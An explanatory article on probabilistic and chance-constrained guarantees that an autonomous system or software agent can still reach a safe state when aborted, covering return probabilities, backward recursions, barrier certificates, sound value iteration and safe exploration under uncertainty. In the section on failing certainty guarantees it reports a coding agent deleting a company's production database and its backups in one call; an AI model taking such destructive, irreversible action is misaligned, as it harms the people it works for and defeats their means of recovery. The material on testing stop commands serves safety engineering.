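# Probabilistic and chance-constrained guarantees of keeping a safe state reachable

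## What it means to promise a safe way out with a stated probability

A probabilistic guarantee of recoverability means that an autonomous system, at any point in a run of stated length, can stop its task and reach a safe condition with at least a stated probability. The system might be a drone that must be able to land, or a program that edits a live database and must be able to leave the data usable. Such guarantees come from control theory and from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. They also matter for software agents (language models that act through tools), because tools sometimes fail and some of their effects remain after the run ends.

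At each step the agent is in a *state*, which includes everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next, such as a car's position and speed, or the contents of a database and the jobs still running on it. The agent takes an *action*, and the world moves to a new state, partly by chance. A *Markov decision process* is a model with states, actions, and a known probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means the model assumes that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and it may use randomness and the history.

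A *safe state* is one in which people can leave the agent stopped without further harm. A helicopter is in a safe state after landing but not while hovering, because it then needs fuel and a working controller to avoid crashing. An *abort* means giving up the task and trying to reach a safe state, and the *backup policy* is the policy the agent follows during an abort. A car's backup policy may simply be to brake.

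Stopping a software system does not necessarily leave it in a safe state. The EU's AI Act describes a stop procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that pending actions may continue after a stop and completed changes remain. A proper abort therefore takes several actions. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, an agent passes the interruption test if it pauses, either holds or cancels queued operations, keeps a checkpoint, reports its status and waits for explicit clearance to resume.

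If the agent has already changed something, the backup policy may also have to reverse the change. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, describes other systems that keep a stack of executed actions to undo, or that run compensating actions in reverse order, such as refunding a payment. These repairs can also do damage, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes restores that repeat an earlier effect or revive a permission that should have lapsed.

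A safe state need not be the state the agent started from. Reversibility in classical planning is stricter, because it requires some sequence of actions that restores the state before the action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million tool calls, as classified by the company's own model, Claude. Its example is an email to a customer, which cannot be unsent. The agent can usually still stop without harm after sending it, so the 0.8% figure does not measure how often agents lose access to a safe state.

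### A four-state example

In this example, an agent maintains a live database. In the state Clean, no change is under way, and in Half-done, the agent has applied part of a change. Safe stop is the only safe state, and no action leads from Stuck to safety. The probabilities are illustrative.

| From | Action | Intended result | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | stop | Safe stop, 0.999 | Stuck, 0.001 |
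| Clean | careful step | Clean, 0.9999 | Stuck, 0.0001 |
| Clean | start change | Half-done, 1 | none |
| Half-done | stop | Safe stop, 0.95 | Stuck, 0.05 |
| Half-done | undo | Clean, 0.99 | Stuck, 0.01 |
| Half-done | push on | Clean, 0.98 | Stuck, 0.02 |

Safe stop and Stuck have no rows because the run never leaves them.

### The promise with certainty, and why it fails

When the model has no randomness, the promise is that from every state the agent visits, some backup policy is certain to reach a safe state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact version for physical systems. It defines a region the system must never leave and a smaller terminal set inside that region. A policy's recoverable set contains the states from which the policy keeps the system in the permitted region for a time T and has it in the terminal set at the end. A backup policy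 must also keep the system in the terminal set once it is there, which formalizes the idea that the machine can be left alone.

If the model is exact, a controller can keep this promise indefinitely. Before each move, it simulates the move followed by the backup policy, and it makes the move only if the simulated path is safe and ends in the terminal set. If a move fails the check, the controller switches to the backup policy that the previous check approved.

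This argument fails when a system is subject to random disturbances, such as wind or changing friction, because one simulation is no longer enough to predict what will happen. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) addresses such systems. Unless the disturbances have a limit, every step carries some chance of one large enough to defeat any backup policy. When the limit is known, engineers can sometimes still guarantee safety with certainty by finding a *robust invariant set*, a set of states that no disturbance the model allows can push the system out of.

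Tools that can fail seldom come with a stated limit on the probability of failure. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that runs a language model's tools, notes that a stop command races against running tools, retries, approval requests and helper agents. One of its stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and no cause was found. In another case, a coding agent removed its own means of recovery. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, said the agent had deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in a single call.

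In the four-state example, an agent that must be certain of a safe way out could never start work. Even "stop" from Clean fails one time in a thousand, so Safe stop is the only state that meets the requirement. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) drew the same conclusion about robots in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They argued that an *almost-sure* promise, one that holds with probability one, is too restrictive for most environments because some very unlikely sequence of events can nearly always break the machine. They let the user choose the probability instead.

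### Return probability, recoverable set and staying probability

The *return probability* of a state s, written q(s), is the chance that the best backup policy reaches a safe state from s within a set number of steps. From Clean, the agent's best option is to stop at once, so q(Clean) = 0.999. From Half-done, the return probability depends on the time allowed. With one step, the agent can only press "stop", so q(Half-done) = 0.95. With two steps, it can undo the change and then stop, which succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. In larger models, one can compute these values recursively, working backwards from the time limit.

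The *recoverable set* R_q contains all states whose return probability is at least q. In the example, R_0.999 consists of Safe stop and Clean. R_0.95 also includes Half-done, while R_0.98 includes it only if the abort may take two steps. The choice of q determines how much useful work the agent can do. Half-done's return probability stays below 0.99 however much time the abort is given, so an operator who requires the agent to stay in R_0.99 forbids it to start any change.

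Whether a state is recoverable depends on the available responses as well as the state itself. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *RESCUE*, using simulated robot arms run by a learned controller. They saved the full state at intervals, restored each saved state repeatedly and counted how often a given response still completed the task. They called a state recoverable if the best response succeeded with at least a chosen probability. With that threshold at one half, 14 of 66 failed runs had contained a recoverable state when the only response was to carry on. Allowing a scripted manoeuvre as well, in which the arm freezes, backs off and tries again, raised the count to 34. In other conditions the manoeuvre made recovery less likely. The study measured task completion, so its results don't show how often a safe stop was possible. However, its definition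 of recoverability has the same form as R_q, which therefore also depends on the available responses.

The PocketOS case shows this more crudely. The backups the company could reach were gone, but its hosting provider, Railway, also kept disaster backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with the founder. Whether the agent's call was reversible depends on whether one counts Railway's means of recovery or only the company's.

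The path to the safe state also matters. Li and Bastani call a state recoverable only if, with the required probability, every state along the backup path is safe and the path ends where it should. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, call this a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach the target without ever leaving the permitted region. In the four-state example, Stuck stands for every kind of harm, so reaching Safe stop implies having avoided it.

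The return probability concerns one moment. A run has many, and the *staying probability* p covers them together. It is the chance that the agent remains in the recoverable set for the whole run of N steps:

p = P(s_0, s_1, …, s_N all lie in R_q),

where s_t is the state after t steps and N is the *horizon*. Schmid and Lygeros define the same quantity for any set of states and any policy.

### Why an abort succeeds with probability at least p times q

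Suppose a supervisor orders an abort after T steps, where T is at most N and nobody knows it in advance. With probability p the run stays in R_q throughout, and whenever it does, it is in R_q at step T, whatever T turns out to be. So the chance of being in R_q when the order comes is at least p. From any state in R_q the best backup policy reaches a safe state with probability at least q, and by the Markov assumption nothing that happened earlier changes that. Multiplying,

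P(the abort succeeds) ≥ p × q.

The abort time T may depend on anything that has happened so far. The bound holds even if the supervisor waits for the worst-looking moment, because p covers the whole path. It would not hold if the agent were only guaranteed to be in R_q with probability p at each separate step. A supervisor who always called the abort just as the agent left R_q would then abort outside R_q with probability far greater than 1 − p.

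The most important assumption is that the state contains everything relevant to the abort. Suppose a network fault both alarms the supervisor and blocks the undo command. If the model's state omits the network's condition, q will be an average over good and bad days, but most aborts will happen on the bad ones. People order aborts when something looks wrong, so this is probably the most common way a correct calculation leads to a wrong promise.

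After 1,000 careful steps from Clean, the agent is still in Clean with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 0.9048. If it is then ordered to stop, "Stop" works with probability 0.999, so the abort succeeds with probability 0.9048 × 0.999, or about 0.904. Here the bound p × q is exact because the agent cannot return from Stuck. When the agent has some chance of returning from states outside R_q, the true probability is higher than the bound.

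The roughly 10% chance of failure combines two risks. An abort can fail when the agent tries it, or the agent can drift into states with no good way back, long before anyone orders an abort and without any visible sign. Of 1,000 such runs, about 95 will have drifted into Stuck before the order comes, and one more will fail during the abort. A perfectly reliable abort would raise the success rate from 0.904 to 0.905, while halving the risk of a careful step would raise it to 0.950.

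An engineer who tests the stop button only on a freshly started agent measures a 0.999 probability of returning to a safe state and misses nearly all of the danger. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends testing the stop in each phase of the work, such as before a request, while a tool is running, and during the wait before a retry. This comes closer to measuring the probability for each state, but it still misses drift unless the tests include agents that have been running for a long time.

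In Half-done, the risk comes from stopping instead. An agent that has just started a change has had no time to drift, but pressing "stop" fails 5% of the time. Undoing the change first cuts that to about 1.1%. A better backup policy would therefore reduce the risk, but more cautious work beforehand would not.

### What every such promise must state

In the example, the complete promise is that if the table is right, then over 1,000 careful steps starting from Clean, an abort that anyone orders at any moment reaches Safe stop in one step with probability at least 0.903. The probability is meaningless if any part of this promise is left out.

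- The starting states. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, take the worst case over a declared set of them. An agent that starts in Half-done and has to undo a change before its 1,000 careful steps ends at 0.895.

- The horizon. After 100 careful steps the figure is 0.989, and after 10,000 it is 0.37. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that under noise with no upper limit, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian kind added at every step, the probability of staying safe for ever is zero.

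- The time allowed for the abort. It moves Half-done from 0.95 to 0.989. Database engineers already set a recovery-time objective and measure a recovery-success rate, but the authors of *Always-On Agents* found that research on agents' memory had not taken up these terms, and they found no shared benchmark for comparing the recovery methods they surveyed. The PocketOS outage lasted 30 hours by Computing's account, so the recovery counts as a success under a limit of two days and as a failure under a limit of one hour.

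- The probability, preferably as p and q separately. The product 0.904 could equally come from a reliable agent with a poor stop button, which would need a different repair.

- The model. The transition probabilities may be wrong, and it is not enough that a way back exists under each candidate model. Moldovan and Abbeel give a case with two equally likely worlds, in which the route home runs through one place or through another. A return policy exists in both, but an agent that does not know which world it is in cannot pick the right one.

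- The confidence, meaning how sure the data make us that the stated bound is true. Li and Bastani keep the two numbers apart. In their method ε is the chance that noise defeats the backup policy, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample of simulated runs led the algorithm to approve a state it should have rejected. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* advises repeating the stop tests most prone to races thirty times. A stop that fails one time in ten would still pass all thirty about 4% of the time, so thirty clean passes support, at roughly 95% confidence, a success rate of about 0.9. They do not support 0.999.

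## Computing the chance of getting back to a safe state

When the transition probabilities are known, a short recursion that works backwards from the end of the abort gives the exact return probability for every state at once, so there is no need to estimate it by triggering the abort thousands of times. For large models, every practical method is approximate. A method that can overestimate the return probability can't support a guarantee about the chance of return, however small the error usually is.

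### The recursion

Let V_k(s) be the return probability of state s when the abort may take k steps. With no steps left, V_0 is 1 in a safe state and 0 everywhere else. For k of 1 or more,

V_k(s) = 1 if s is a safe state,

V_k(s) = 0 if s is stuck, meaning that no action leads from it to safety,

V_k(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{k−1}(s′) otherwise.

For each action, the last line sums the values of the possible next states s′, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. The value of s is the sum for the best action. The Markov assumption justifies this step because, once the agent has moved, its chance of completing the abort in the remaining k − 1 steps depends only on the new state.

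In the four-state example the recursion settles almost at once.

| Steps allowed | V(Clean) | V(Half-done) | Best action in Half-done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.95 | stop |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.98901 | undo |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.98901 | undo |

With two steps allowed, undoing and then stopping is more likely to succeed than pushing on and then stopping, which succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.999 = 0.97902. The last row is the same as the one before it, so all later rows would be the same too. Extra time therefore brings Half-done into R_0.98 but never into R_0.99.

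The table also gives the backup policy, since the best action in each row is the one to take with that many steps left. The policy depends on the time remaining. For example, an agent in Half-done should undo if it has two steps left and stop if it has one. The policy doesn't need memory or randomness. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove the corresponding result for staying inside a safe set: no policy that uses history or randomness can do better than the best policy that depends only on the current state and time.

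### Forbidden states and the link between reaching and staying

The reach-avoid version adds a set of permitted states. The value is 1 in the target and 0 in any forbidden state. In every other state it is the best action's average, as before. A path through a forbidden state therefore counts as a failure even if it ends safely.

Suppose that undoing a change in the example briefly exposed customers' records, and that the operator forbade such exposure. The undo would then pass through a state with value 0, so the best plan left in Half-done would be to push on and then stop. The value of Half-done would fall from 0.989 to 0.979, and Half-done would drop out of R_0.98 even though the same physical route to Safe stop still existed.

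A backward recursion gives the chance that a run stays in a set A for N steps. It starts by giving each state in A the value 1 and every other state 0. In each of N passes, a state in A takes the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities, and a state outside A keeps the value 0. A run stays in A exactly when it never reaches a state outside A, so the chance of staying is 1 minus the chance of reaching the complement of A within N steps. Schmid and Lygeros prove that, when there is a choice of actions, the highest chance of reaching a target equals 1 minus the lowest chance of staying outside it, and the highest chance of staying in a set equals 1 minus the lowest chance of reaching its complement.

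This makes it important to choose the right policy for each calculation. The maximum is correct for the return probability, because the backup policy is supposed to be the best one, but it is usually wrong for the staying probability p. For example, the set R_0.99 contains Clean and Safe stop, and the recursion with a maximum gives 0.999 as the best chance of staying there for 1,000 steps from Clean. The policy that achieves this presses "stop" immediately and does no work, which beats working carefully over any horizon longer than ten steps. Replacing the maximum with the action the agent will actually take, the careful step, gives the working agent's probability of 0.9048.

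If nobody knows what the agent will do, the relevant figure is the minimum chance over all policies. Schmid and Lygeros also give recursions for this case. In the example, R_0.95 includes Half-done. The worst agent alternates between starting a change and pushing on, at a 2% risk each time, and presses "stop" from Half-done at the end. Its chance of staying in R_0.95 for 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. A guarantee that covers every possible agent is therefore useless here unless something, such as a shield, limits the agent's actions.

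### Continuous states, linear programs and grids

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) credits the exact recursion for staying safe to a 2008 paper by Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry, and the reach-avoid recursion to a 2010 paper by Summers and Lygeros. Both papers deal with systems that combine continuous quantities, such as speed, with discrete modes, such as a gear. Because of the continuous quantities, the sum over next states becomes an integral, and the value becomes a function on a continuum of states. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that nobody can solve such a recursion exactly in practice, because each of uncountably many states has its own optimization problem.

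Linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest weighted sum of some unknowns subject to linear inequalities, offers another route to the same values. Let C and H be the return probabilities of Clean and Half-done with no limit on the time for the abort. Each action contributes one inequality:

C ≥ 0.999, C ≥ 0.9999 C, C ≥ H,

H ≥ 0.95, H ≥ 0.99 C, H ≥ 0.98 C.

The smallest numbers that satisfy all six inequalities are C = 0.999 and H = 0.98901, as before. Schmid and Lygeros show that such programs also agree with the recursion for continuous systems, except on a set of states too small to affect the sum. They acknowledge that the programs take no less computation to solve. Using a solution that satisfies the inequalities but is not the smallest is risky, because at least one of its values is too high. For example, C = H = 1 satisfies all six.

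The most common approximation is to divide the states into cells and treat each cell as a single state. Schmid and Lygeros did this for a simulated robot that had to reach the corner of a 50-metre-square room without hitting a wall. At each step the robot turned, then moved three metres in a direction disturbed by noise. Computing 20 steps took 4 seconds on a 25 × 25 grid and 90 seconds on a 100 × 100 grid. They also built the value function from smooth bumps spread over the room. This took 5,355 seconds with 20 × 20 bumps and tended to give higher probabilities of success than the grid did, which is the dangerous direction for an error when certifying a way back.

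The memory and computation a grid needs grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The robot needed only two coordinates, but a drone needs at least six, three for position and three for velocity. With 100 divisions per coordinate, the drone's grid has 10^12 cells, and the probabilities of moving from one cell to another need additional storage.

Treating a cell as a single point also leaves an unknown error, since its edge may be riskier than its centre. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe how to account for this error by computing the range of possible transition probabilities over each cell, then running the recursion with the worst combination in that range. This gives a true lower bound on the chance of staying safe. Using the best combination instead gives an upper bound, so the actual chance lies between the two.

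Their test case is a point on a line that starts within 0.25 of zero and receives a random Gaussian push, with standard deviation 0.1, at every step. It must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps, and its true chance of doing so is 0.9884. Cells of width 0.1 (20 cells) gave a lower bound of about 0.75, and cells of width 0.02 (100 cells) gave 0.975. They prove that the bound converges to the true value as the cells shrink. But even with 100 cells on a one-dimensional problem, the bound allows a 2.5% chance of failure, about twice the true chance.

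### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate bounds the risk without a grid. One looks for a function B on the states that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and rises by at most c per step on average from any state inside it. If such a function exists, then

P(the run leaves the safe set within N steps) ≤ B(s_0) + cN.

The proof freezes each run at the moment it leaves the safe set. The average of B over all runs starts at B(s_0) and grows by at most c per step, so after N steps it is at most B(s_0) + cN. B is at least 1 for every run that has left and nonnegative for the others, so the share of runs that have left is at most this average, and therefore at most B(s_0) + cN. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to a 1967 book by Kushner on stochastic stability.

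For an agent taking careful steps from Clean, let B be 0 in Clean and 1 in Stuck. The average rise in B per step is 0.0001, so the bound on the chance of getting stuck within N steps is 0.0001 × N. At 1,000 steps the bound is 0.1, and the true chance is 0.095. At 10,000 steps the bound is 1, which is uninformative, while the true chance is 0.63. The bound weakens because it adds the full risk at every step, even for runs that are already stuck.

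In larger systems c causes more trouble, since one number must cover the worst state in the safe set. In the random-push example, suppose B is 0 inside the set and 1 outside. From a point at the edge, the next push leads out half the time, so c is about 0.5 and the bound is useless after two steps, although most runs never go near the edge. A smoother B gives a better bound. Engineers usually search for one among polynomials, using sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Laurenti and Lahijanian obtained a lower bound on safety of 0.8275 with a polynomial of degree 4 and 0.8386 with degree 12. Degree 16 brought no further gain, so the bound on the risk stayed at 16%, while the real risk was 1.2%. The method solves one optimization problem and needs no cells, at least when the dynamics are polynomial. It still suffers from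 the curse of dimension, because the number of polynomial terms also grows quickly with the number of coordinates.

Much recent work tries to close this gap by letting B change more flexibly. Xue (2024), in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, lets B grow in proportion to its current value as well as by a constant, so that it can rise quickly near the edge and hardly at all in the middle. In one example, a point starts at 0.2 and moves by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 at each of 30 steps. In simulation, its chance of leaving the interval from −1 to 1 is about 0.0085. The rule that B may rise by at most c per step gave an upper bound of 0.1351. An older variant, which requires B to shrink in proportion to its value apart from a constant, gave 0.9427. Allowing growth of 10% per step lowered the bound to 0.0398, which is still nearly five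 times the simulated chance. In the paper's other example, the plain constant gave the tightest upper bound of the settings tried, so the engineer has to try several growth rates.

All of these are upper bounds on the chance of leaving. Guaranteeing a return requires a lower bound on the chance of arriving, which the standard argument can't provide because it only bounds probabilities from above. Chen and colleagues instead compare the certificate with the recursion itself. If a function lies below the recursion's value at the last step, and the conditions keep it below at each earlier step, it is a lower bound at the start. Their conditions make the function strongly negative in forbidden states to offset the amount by which it may rise on average elsewhere.

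They tested the result on a system whose state is multiplied by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5 at each of 50 steps. Its exact chance of reaching the target safely is 0.7708. With polynomials of degree 14, the new certificate guaranteed a chance of at least 0.6080, against 0.5732 for the previous method. Xue had already reached 0.6128 with the previous method and degree-20 polynomials, so the new certificate's advantage is mostly that it gives a similar guarantee with less computation. Their relaxed condition for staying safe barely lowered the best upper bound on the risk in that system, from 0.5903 to 0.5891, and did not change it in a second system. Its main benefit was that they did not have to choose the settings carefully.

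*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) removes a different restriction, the requirement in some earlier conditions for a function with a finite maximum. That requirement excludes ordinary polynomials when the state can be arbitrarily large. In a model of two interacting populations over 50 steps, the new upper bound on the chance of staying safe was 0.8202, close to the simulated 0.8141, while the older condition gave 0.9445. An upper bound can't certify safety, but it can show that a guarantee is impossible, such as a 0.9 chance of staying safe in this system.

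Until recently, a failed search for a certificate left open whether the system was too risky or the method too weak. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) settles this for a class of continuous-time systems. It proves that if the chance of leaving the safe set is strictly below the required limit from every starting state, a polynomial certificate of some finite degree exists. If the dynamics are also polynomial, a search through higher and higher degrees will find it. A failed search at one degree still doesn't show that the system is too risky, because a certificate may exist at a higher degree. The theorem assumes, among other things, a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary and noise that acts in every direction.

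Xue's function may vary with time, which helps in the example. Let B be the true chance of getting stuck in the remaining steps, which is 1 − 0.9999^k in Clean with k careful steps to go. The average of B never rises, so c is 0 and the bound is exact. This B is what the recursion computes, and it depends on the time remaining, so a function that doesn't vary with time can't match it.

### Why stopping the recursion early can be dangerous

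Running the recursion k times gives the exact answer for an abort of k steps. When the question has no time limit, such as whether the agent will ever reach a stuck state, the procedure is called value iteration. The values start at 0 and rise towards the answer but may never reach it, so the computation needs a stopping rule. Wherever it stops, every value is at or below the true probability, so the computed chance of getting stuck can be too low.

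Underestimating the chance of return is cautious, because the agent's true chance is at least as high as the estimate, but underestimating the chance of disaster makes the agent look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) say in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is why they cannot build a shield directly on value iteration, since a shield needs an upper bound on the chance of disaster.

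The usual rule was to stop value iteration once the values had almost stopped changing. This rule works badly for long-running agents, because a small risk per step produces small changes per round. Consider an agent that takes careful steps from Clean for ever. It will certainly get stuck eventually, so the true value is 1, but the first round gives 0.0001. If the engineer stops when a round changes the value by less than 0.001, the calculation ends there, with an answer ten thousand times too small. A tolerance of one in a million gives a better answer, 0.99 after about 46,000 rounds, but the error is still ten thousand times the tolerance.

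*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that until about a decade earlier, value iteration in popular model checkers, the programs that verify such models, gave only lower bounds and had no sound rule for stopping. However, *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that on most case studies the method had converged fast enough for the reported value to be within the intended error.

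Interval iteration fixes this by running a second recursion that starts every undecided state at 1 instead of 0. The true value always lies between the two results, so the engineer can stop when they are close enough. For the agent that takes careful steps forever, the upper value stays at 1 while the lower one climbs, and the wide gap after the first round shows that it is far too early to stop.

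The two recursions can also find the smallest possible chance of ever reaching Stuck, which is the number a shield needs. Starting from Clean, this chance is 0.001, achieved by stopping at once. The recursion from below gives 0 in the first round and 0.0001 in the second, because over so short a horizon an agent can avoid most of the danger by putting it off. It reaches 0.001 only in the twelfth round, whereas the recursion from above reaches it after one.

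Interval iteration can fail to close the gap if the agent can wait without risk. Suppose Clean had a "wait" action that changed nothing and never failed. Clean's upper value for the best return probability would start at 1 and stay there, because waiting always leads back to a state with value 1, although the true answer would still be 0.999. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) states the convergence result only for models without such loops, apart from the final states. Other models need a transformation first so that the equations have a single solution.

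You can also check an upper bound without knowing how it was found. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use what they call an inductive upper bound, a set of proposed risks that one more round of the recursion does not increase. In the example, suppose the proposed risks are 0.001 for Clean, 0.011 for Half-done, 0 for Safe stop and 1 for Stuck. One round gives 0.001 for Clean, by stopping, and 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099 for Half-done, by undoing the change. Neither number increased, so further rounds can't raise them either. The numbers converge to values no smaller than the true risks, so both proposals are valid upper bounds.

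*Optimistic Value Iteration* builds on this check. It runs ordinary value iteration until the values seem to settle, raises them slightly, and tests whether the raised values are inductive, trying again if they are not. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) is another method, which computes upper bounds as it iterates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list these two and interval iteration as the fastest general methods they know, with none clearly best.

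## Being recalled at an unknown moment

The recursion for the return probability requires known transition probabilities, which an agent exploring unfamiliar ground doesn't have. The agent also seldom knows when someone will recall it. Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety for this situation in 2012, and a lot of later work builds on their definition. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually make up for any mistake. The assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which can't recover from a crash.

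### One return policy for every possible world

The agent leaves a home state s_0 and follows an outbound policy π_o. At the *recall time* T someone orders it back, and it switches to a return policy π_r. Its uncertainty about the world takes the form of a *belief* β, a probability distribution over possible sets of transition probabilities P. The outbound policy is safe at level δ if some return policy satisfies

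E_β [ Σ_s Pr(S_T = s | P, π_o) × Pr(reach s_0 from s | P, π_r) ] ≥ δ,

where S_T is the state at the moment of recall and E_β averages over the worlds in the belief. In words, pick a possible world, let the agent explore until the recall, and work out the chance that the return policy brings it home. The average of that chance, over worlds and recall times, must be at least δ. A high δ is strict here, whereas Li and Bastani used the same letter for a chance of error.

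The agent must choose its return policy π_r before it knows which world is real, so it has to use the same policy in all of them. For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that a recall has probability 1 − γ after every step. With γ = 0.999, the mean recall time is about 1,000 steps. Their method also works for a recall at a fixed step.

The condition keeps its form if a set of safe states replaces s_0. It assumes that home is a good state to return to, which is less obvious for software agents, since they often return to a saved state. In file-editing tests, *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) found that an accurate restore followed by a successful finish can hide that the agent resumed from a point the rules did not allow.

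### Three simpler definitions that fail

Whether a state or action is safe can depend on the rest of the policy, so it is not enough to list the safe states and actions and forbid the others. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with a small model in which an action *a*, taken once at the start, succeeds with probability 0.8. One policy takes *a* and then moves back and forth without further risk, so it is safe at level 0.8. Another takes *a* and then repeats an action *c* that goes wrong one time in ten, so it ends in a dead end with probability one. Both policies start with *a* and pass through the same state, and a list would have to classify that action and state the same way for both.

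The same happens in the database example, where the chance of a successful stop falls with every careful step even though the state and the action never change. This objection doesn't apply to the recoverable set R_q, which only describes the states from which a return would work. How long the agent stays in those states depends on the policy.

One could instead require only that a way back exist in each possible world. In the earlier case of two equally likely worlds with different routes home, the trip meets this weaker condition with probability one. But if a wrong turn is a dead end, any single return policy gets home only half the time.

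The last shortcut is to average the transition probabilities over the belief and plan as if the average were the real world. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one where undoing a database change always works and one where it never does, and the agent can retry after a failure. In the averaged model each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 0.999. The true probability is 0.5 however many times the agent tries, because either every attempt works or none does. Moldovan and Abbeel give a three-state model in which averaging makes an unsafe policy look safe for a similar reason.

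### A hard problem and a cautious substitute

Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a journey. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three statements, and the puzzle is to find truth values that make at least one statement in every clause true. The agent leaves home for a state S and waits there for the recall. For each clause, the way home passes through one of three states, one for each statement, and the agent can leave a state only if its statement is true. The belief makes every combination of truth values equally likely, so some return policy has a nonzero chance of success exactly when the formula has a solution.

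The proof shows that it is hard to judge whether a given outing is safe, although an agent could always stay safe by staying at home. The difficulty comes from not knowing the world. In an earlier workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel showed that the whole problem becomes a linear program when the transition probabilities are known.

Their substitute uses the averaged model after all, but charges a penalty for uncertainty. For each state s and action a the penalty is

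σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E_β [ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ],

where p is the average of P over the belief. It is zero when the agent knows the probabilities and negative otherwise. A chance of getting home lies between 0 and 1, so an error of a given size in one transition probability can cost at most that much. Adding the penalties therefore gives a number that is never above the true average chance of return.

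In the undo example, the success probability is 0 or 1 with an average of 0.5, so σ = −0.5. The value v of trying until it works satisfies v = −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5v, which gives v = 0. The averaged model gives almost 1 and the true value is 0.5, so the penalised value is safe but far too pessimistic. Moldovan and Abbeel found that the penalty was twice as large as necessary in their terrain experiments, and halving it here gives exactly 0.5.

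The computation then splits into two ordinary planning problems, both solvable by linear programming. The first is to find the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home from each state. The second is to find the outbound policy that explores most while keeping the penalised average chance of return at or above δ.

### Grid worlds and a crater on Mars

In the grid-world experiments, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level, and it sees only the squares next to it. An agent that just heads for unseen squares gets stuck in pits. In randomly generated grids, the safety constraint increased the fraction of the map that the agent uncovered, because an agent that isn't trapped can keep exploring. In one case, the agent could return for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the true chance of return was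 0.8. The method estimated it at 0.6, so the agent made the move only when δ was 0.6 or less.

The Mars experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km patch of real terrain, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel ran it for 15,000 steps with γ = 0.999 and measured how much it reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map.

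| Safety level δ | Reduction in map entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover constrained to 0.98 in the averaged model, without penalties, did as badly. At level 1.0, the rover could not explore at all. The results cover one patch of Mars and measure how much the rover learned, not the share of recalls that would have succeeded. They show that the constraint helps exploration, but they do not test whether the rover could return with the required probability of 0.98.

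The algorithm also differs from the definition because it replans after every move and takes the current state as home each time. δ therefore limits the risk of losing the way back to the agent's current state, not to the original home. A plan could use its whole 2% allowance on its first move, and the next plan would start with a new 2%. After 35 such moves, the agent would more likely than not have lost the way back to where it started.

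### An average over recall times can hide a bad ending

Suppose the database agent takes careful steps for ever, with Safe stop as its home. If the recall comes at step t, the abort succeeds with probability 0.999 × 0.9999^t. Averaging over recall times with mean m gives

0.999 / (1 + 0.0001 m),

which is 0.908 for a mean of 1,000 steps. The policy is therefore safe at level 0.9, although the agent is certain to end up in Stuck if nobody recalls it.

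| Recall at step | Chance of a recall this late or later | Chance that the abort succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.904 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.37 |

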